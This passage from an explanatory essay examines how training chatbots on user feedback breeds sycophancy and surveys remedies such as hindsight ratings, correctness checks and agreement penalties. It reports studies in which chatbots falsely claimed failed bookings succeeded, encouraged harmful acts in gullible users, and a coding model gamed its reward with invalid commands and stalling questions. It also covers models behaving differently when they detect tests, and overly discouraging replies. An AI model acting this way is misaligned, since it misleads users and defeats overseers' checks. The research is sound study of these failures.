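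| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
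| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement with the user's view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviors appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) as the chatbot.

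The booking case is a direct test of accuracy, because the record shows whether a booking went through. The simulated user couldn't see that record and gave good ratings to a false report of success. A person with a cold who can't check a chatbot's claim about antibiotics is in much the same position.

Realistically, not everyone in the therapy-like chats would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the training with only 2% of users doing so. Those users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to advise the rest properly. It still learned to tell the groups apart when the backgrounds contained no signs of gullibility, as long as it could detect some other difference between them.

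High ratings from most users don't protect the rest, because a chatbot can respond differently to different people. If it gives everybody sound advice, 98% of users rate it highly, but it can earn high ratings from all of them by adapting its answers to each user.

Standard tests for sycophancy hardly detected the change. Williams and colleagues ran the tests that Sharma and colleagues had developed, along with a test for toxic language, and the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful replies, the scores were no different. The questions in such tests don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour. Even a test using typical users' conversations would find it in only about one in fifty, so a developer would have to examine conversations like those of the people affected.

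Removing bad examples from the training data helped in only some situations. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked, but it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter didn't remove these conversations because they looked ordinary.

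No real person gave any of these ratings, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, particularly the scenario in which a pleasant first cigarette leads to a good rating. They argue that the 2% result makes realism matter less, because a small minority of users with bad rating habits is enough to cause the problem. They add that an experiment on real users would be expensive and might be unethical, and that Wen and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem with human evaluators.

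This shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it would. The simulated minority rated consistently and had recognisable backgrounds. Real people with the same weakness would be scattered among users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for many different reasons, and a company would normally use other rewards that weaken the effect of the vulnerable users' ratings. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and 2% of that is 10 million people.

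### Code that users keep or reject

Programmers can often find out whether an answer works, so their behaviour should be a better guide to accuracy. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two of its models on what programmers do with the models' output.

The simpler one, Tab, suggests the next change as a programmer types, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

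0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again. Each round of release and collection takes about two hours.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. A chatbot can't withhold a response when someone asks it a question, and if it says it doesn't know, it risks the low satisfaction that people report when an AI refuses to answer.

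Acceptance also doesn't show that code is correct, because a programmer can accept a line in a second without running it. Cursor's reward for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, is based on what happens afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report the results of a live A/B test in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

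The drop in delay makes the other two figures harder to interpret. Users may have complained less partly because they waited less. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, with no change in the replies.

Composer also found ways to increase its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor threw out any example with an invalid tool command. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The number of edits was falling sharply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

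Thumbs feedback had the opposite effect at Meta, where it discouraged clarifying questions. Whether a model asks too many questions or too few can depend on an unintended effect of how a company counts user feedback.

Jackson and colleagues are optimistic that real users will expose such tricks, because a trick that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people trying to get something done. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument is often reasonable for code, since programmers want programs that run and can see when they don't. Cursor also runs each new version through its own coding tests before release, so user behaviour isn't the only check.

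But a quick run doesn't expose every fault, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer might keep an edit to a payment page because it passes a quick test, then find out a month later that it charges some customers twice.

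## Keeping the user signal without training the model to please

Developers don't have to accept a user's first judgement, such as the programmer's on the payment page, and they train models on much besides user signals. The argument about regenerations and picks therefore depends on its fourth premise, that nothing else in training outweighs the tilt towards agreement. Developers can make that premise false by asking users better questions, waiting before asking, changing the reward, or refusing to release a model that flatters people.

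### Asking what was wrong

The easiest remedy is to ask users why they are regenerating an answer. The app could offer buttons such as "wrong", "too long", "didn't answer my question" and "I just want another". The developer could then use "too long" to adjust length and ignore requests for variety. The buttons would remove much of the noise by separating most of the reasons that look identical in a log. But the user with the cold would sincerely press "wrong", so the bias toward pleasing answers would remain.

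A "both wrong" button has a similar limit. It would help developers avoid the misleading labels that come from forced choices, because they would know not to train the model to imitate either answer. But a user who is sure that antibiotics cure colds might press the button when both answers correctly say they don't.

A developer could separate tone from correctness by asking users which answer they enjoyed more and which they think is more likely to be true. People can give different answers to such questions, as Hall and Hart's participants did about enjoyment and learning. But something irrelevant can still affect people's view of the facts, as it did for the French voters when a text appeared all at once. Rewriting both answers in the same tone before showing them would remove one such influence, although a mistaken user could still pick the answer that agrees with them.

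Someone other than the user could judge the facts. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour answers matching their own beliefs, a judge who didn't write the prompt should be less biased. But that judge may not know what the user needed, so a developer could ask the user whether the answer dealt with the question and ask the judge whether it was true.

### Learning from edits

Some users correct an answer instead of replacing it. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on those corrections. An employee might edit a model's draft reply to a customer's complaint before sending it. Coactive learning then trains the model on the draft and the edited text, with no extra work from the employee. It treats the edited text as better than the draft but doesn't assume that it is perfect.

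The theory describes how helpful an edit is with a number, α:

improvement from the edit ≥ α × (best possible score − draft's score) − ξ

The scores measure how much the user values each text, and ξ allows for careless edits that help little or do harm. If a draft is worth 4 to the user, the edited version 7 and an ideal reply 10, the edit achieves half the possible improvement, so α is 0.5. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far, on average, the model's drafts fall short of ideal. The limit is proportional to 1/α, so it doubles if edits are half as helpful, and careless edits raise it further.

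In tests on three tasks, models learned faster from edits than from picks, even when the edits were small or noisy. One likely reason is that users who pick can only choose between texts the model has already written. If both drafts give the wrong delivery date, a user can correct it with an edit but not with a pick.

An edit also shows where the user saw a fault. A developer can tell a changed date from a softened criticism, and could train only on the first. However, the scores in the theory are the user's own, so a user who deletes "antibiotics don't work on colds" from a leaflet counts as having improved it. One of the test tasks was producing positive film reviews, so learning faster on that task didn't mean becoming more accurate.

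### Judging an answer by what it led to

People may rate advice highly because it gives them false hope. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would give more useful ratings once they knew the advice's consequences.

Their main example is an online shop where the chatbot can see each product's features and the customer can't. A purchase that meets the customer's requirement is worth up to 1, depending on its price, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. The purchase then seems to be worth

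0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

After the honest answer, the customer buys nothing, an outcome worth 0, so a customer who rates the conversation immediately has reason to prefer the lie. Once the television arrives, the lie turns out to be worth −1 and the honest answer looks better.

Real consequences can take months to appear and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model predicts the result, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that prediction. The researchers can withhold the chatbot's advice from the model making the prediction, so that overselling a television doesn't improve the predicted result. They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the predictions are imperfect. But the model's mistakes can still reward bad medical advice, for example if it predicts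 that antibiotics will cure a cold.

The researchers trained small chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer, some given immediately and some in hindsight. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' decisions fell. They then recruited 200 people to try two of the trained chatbots in the shop.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
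|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a rating at the end of the chat would barely have distinguished these chatbots, but customers of the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with how well their decisions turned out, while ratings of the other chatbot did correlate with outcomes.

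Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The analysis found rare cases where the AI undermined people's ability to make decisions, and those people initially rated the conversations positively.

The hindsight version improved much less on sycophancy than on shopping. On a general sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original chatbot scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the hindsight version 66.7%. Customers can easily discover a missing feature after a purchase, and they have little personal attachment to the idea that a television has 8K resolution. People may never get such a clear test of their beliefs about politics or a family quarrel.

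The cold is a hard case too, because the user recovers with or without antibiotics. Simulation could help where waiting can't, by showing the evaluator the same week without the antibiotics. But the simulator would have to be medically accurate, and a developer with a simulator that accurate could use it to check the original answer directly.

### Counting approval only after a check

Developers can combine user signals with a correctness check. Adding the two rewards together is risky because a wrong answer can score highest if it pleases users enough. The balance can also shift when someone adds another reward, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A stricter design uses user signals only to choose among answers that pass the check.

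A checker doesn't have to be very accurate to counter a weak preference. In the earlier example, one round of retraining on kept answers raised agreement from 30% to 39%. With a checker that passes 90% of accurate answers but only 20% of wrong ones, agreement would instead fall to 12.5%. Even if the checker passed 60% of wrong answers, agreement would stay at 30%.

The stronger the preference, the better the checker must be. When training on preference pairs multiplied the odds of agreement by six, the checker could pass at most 15% of wrong answers to prevent a rise. The arithmetic also assumes that the checker passes the same share of every kind of wrong answer. In practice, training will favour whichever wrong answers the checker passes, and it may pass some because they are persuasive.

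Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for rewarding correctness, since their models misled evaluators far less often when trained on whether answers were actually correct. But the benefit may not extend to opinions. OLMo 3 grew more agreeable about users' opinions while training on tasks with checkable answers.

Another approach is to use approval only where the user can verify the answer, such as by running a program. This leaves out many of the medical and personal questions where sycophancy matters most, and habits the model learns on code might spread to them anyway. A developer could instead adapt Cai and Li's test for careless pickers, giving more weight to users who have reliably picked accurate answers on questions where the developer knew the right one. But someone who is reliable about Python may be wrong about vaccines.

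Developers can also use user signals to choose which answers to examine, without letting those signals determine which answer wins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's training and safety tests, includes a section on hallucinations in "cases flagged by users". If an independent checker examines each flagged answer, a user who wrongly flags a correction takes up a little of the company's time but teaches the model nothing false. Developers could use regenerations the same way. This seems to me the safest use of them, though errors that no user notices would still go unexamined.

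### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. They require that, when a user holds a false belief, the trained chatbot agree no more often than it did before training. Many chatbots would meet this requirement, including the untrained one, so the researchers choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, measured by KL divergence. This keeps as many of the other improvements as possible.

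They prove that a developer can obtain this chatbot by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every agreeing answer:

corrected reward = r − λA

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if that number is negative. As before, an answer's weight is e^(βr). Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), and this value of λ makes the two average weights equal. The covariance between agreement and weight is then zero, so training leaves the agreement rate unchanged.

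In the antibiotics example, agreeing answers had a weight of 1.5 and corrections had a weight of 1. With β at 1, the penalty on agreeing answers is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and agreement stays at 30%. For the reward model trained on pairs, which favoured agreement six to one, the penalty is about 1.8. Training can still improve clarity or layout within each group, because every agreeing answer gets the same penalty.

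Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing a false belief. This guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average, so it could still rise on some subjects. Neither version fixes a model that was sycophantic before preference training, as SmolLM3 was.

The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be another language model, a small classifier, or a measurement of the chatbot's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they haven't tested their own penalty in training. "You're right, antibiotics will clear that up" is easy to detect. The softer answer from the original example, that many people feel better after a course of antibiotics,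 is harder to detect because it never states the false claim. If the detector misses it, training will push the chatbot towards that kind of evasive agreement.

The detector must also recognise when a belief is false, because mistaking a true belief for a false one would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right. Suppose a user correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the chatbot would agree 95% of the time. If the reward model otherwise scores agreement and disagreement equally, wrongly applying the 1.8 penalty with β at 1 would reduce the agreement rate to 76%. A developer who can reliably identify false beliefs already has much of what a correctness check requires, so the penalty is most useful when recognising a false belief is easier than grading a whole answer.

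### Tests that can block a release

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, the only evidence its staff had against good A/B results came from what the company called "vibe checks" (quoted by Willison). A formal sycophancy test gives staff a score to weigh against those results. Managers must still be willing to block a launch over a bad score, and they are more likely to do so if they decide in advance what score is unacceptable.

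Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those where people wanted personal guidance. It used another classifier to measure sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to the results that Willison (2026) quotes, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

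Those subjects have no answer key, and people often have strong feelings about them. Anthropic produced guidance data for training Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that its sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects. This is fairly direct evidence against the fourth premise, since a developer reduced sycophancy while still training on human preferences. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had trained the same model with and without the extra data, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

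In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that sycophancy and hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's recent system cards focus on related problems. The GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on model safety and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, but they include tests for deceiving users about code and about a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". A model that hides a failed search to keep a user happy puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, much like Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, but it may not be agreeing with any mistaken belief.

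Outside research is less encouraging about the general trend. Губайловский's Russian news report from November 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), covers a Stanford study of how known weaknesses in language models have changed over the years. In the study, nearly half the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because one company's models can improve while models in general don't.

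Tests that use only short questions may also understate sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 users and found that models tended to be more agreeable when they had this context. The largest increases came with memory profiles, which summarise what a chatbot knows about a user. Such a profile raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Invented conversations unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, with a 15% increase in Llama 4 Scout. A release test should therefore include long conversations and stored memories, since many people will use the product with both.

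Newer models can often tell when they are being tested, which creates a further problem. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity in behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model disagrees more readily because it suspects a sycophancy test, its score will make it look less sycophantic than it is with ordinary users.

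You also can't tell from a good score which training signal produced it. OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data for GPT-5.2. That description could include thumbs, picks and regenerated answers, or none of them. Anthropic trains Claude with rewards for appropriate answers and defines "appropriate" partly through preference data collected from real people, but it doesn't specify in that description how much of the data comes from ordinary users. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's newest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful changes in its summary of training.

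If a model stops flattering people, its developer may have dropped a biased signal, outweighed it with other training, or never used it. A developer that only outweighed the bias could bring it back in the next version by changing another reward, even if the user signal stays the same.

### When a model resists too much

A developer could avoid the problem by ignoring what users do, but would lose information that is hard to get elsewhere. A paid rater may miss what a user meant, as ChatGPT often did in Kim and colleagues' survey. If a chatbot refuses to comment on a photo of a mole, a rater with safety instructions may approve of the caution. But if a thousand users ask again, the company learns that people need some kind of answer, even if the right one is to see a doctor this week.

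Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Along with the improvements in Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which it defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This doesn't show that the anti-sycophancy training caused the increase, but it is a reason to measure both faults, since a company that tracked only flattery would have missed the increase.

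Testing a chatbot only on mistaken objections can encourage stubbornness. Suppose 100 users object to a chatbot's answer, and 70 of them have spotted a real mistake. A chatbot that always gives way ends up right 70 times, while one that never does ends up right 30 times. A test containing only the 30 mistaken users would give the stubborn chatbot a perfect score. Anthropic's classifier counts holding a position under challenge as a good sign, which makes sense only if the position is justified.

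Each prompt should therefore appear in two versions, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. For example, the user with the cold could be paired with someone whose supposed cold has lasted three weeks and whose doctor has found a bacterial infection. This second user would be right to object if the chatbot repeated that antibiotics won't help.
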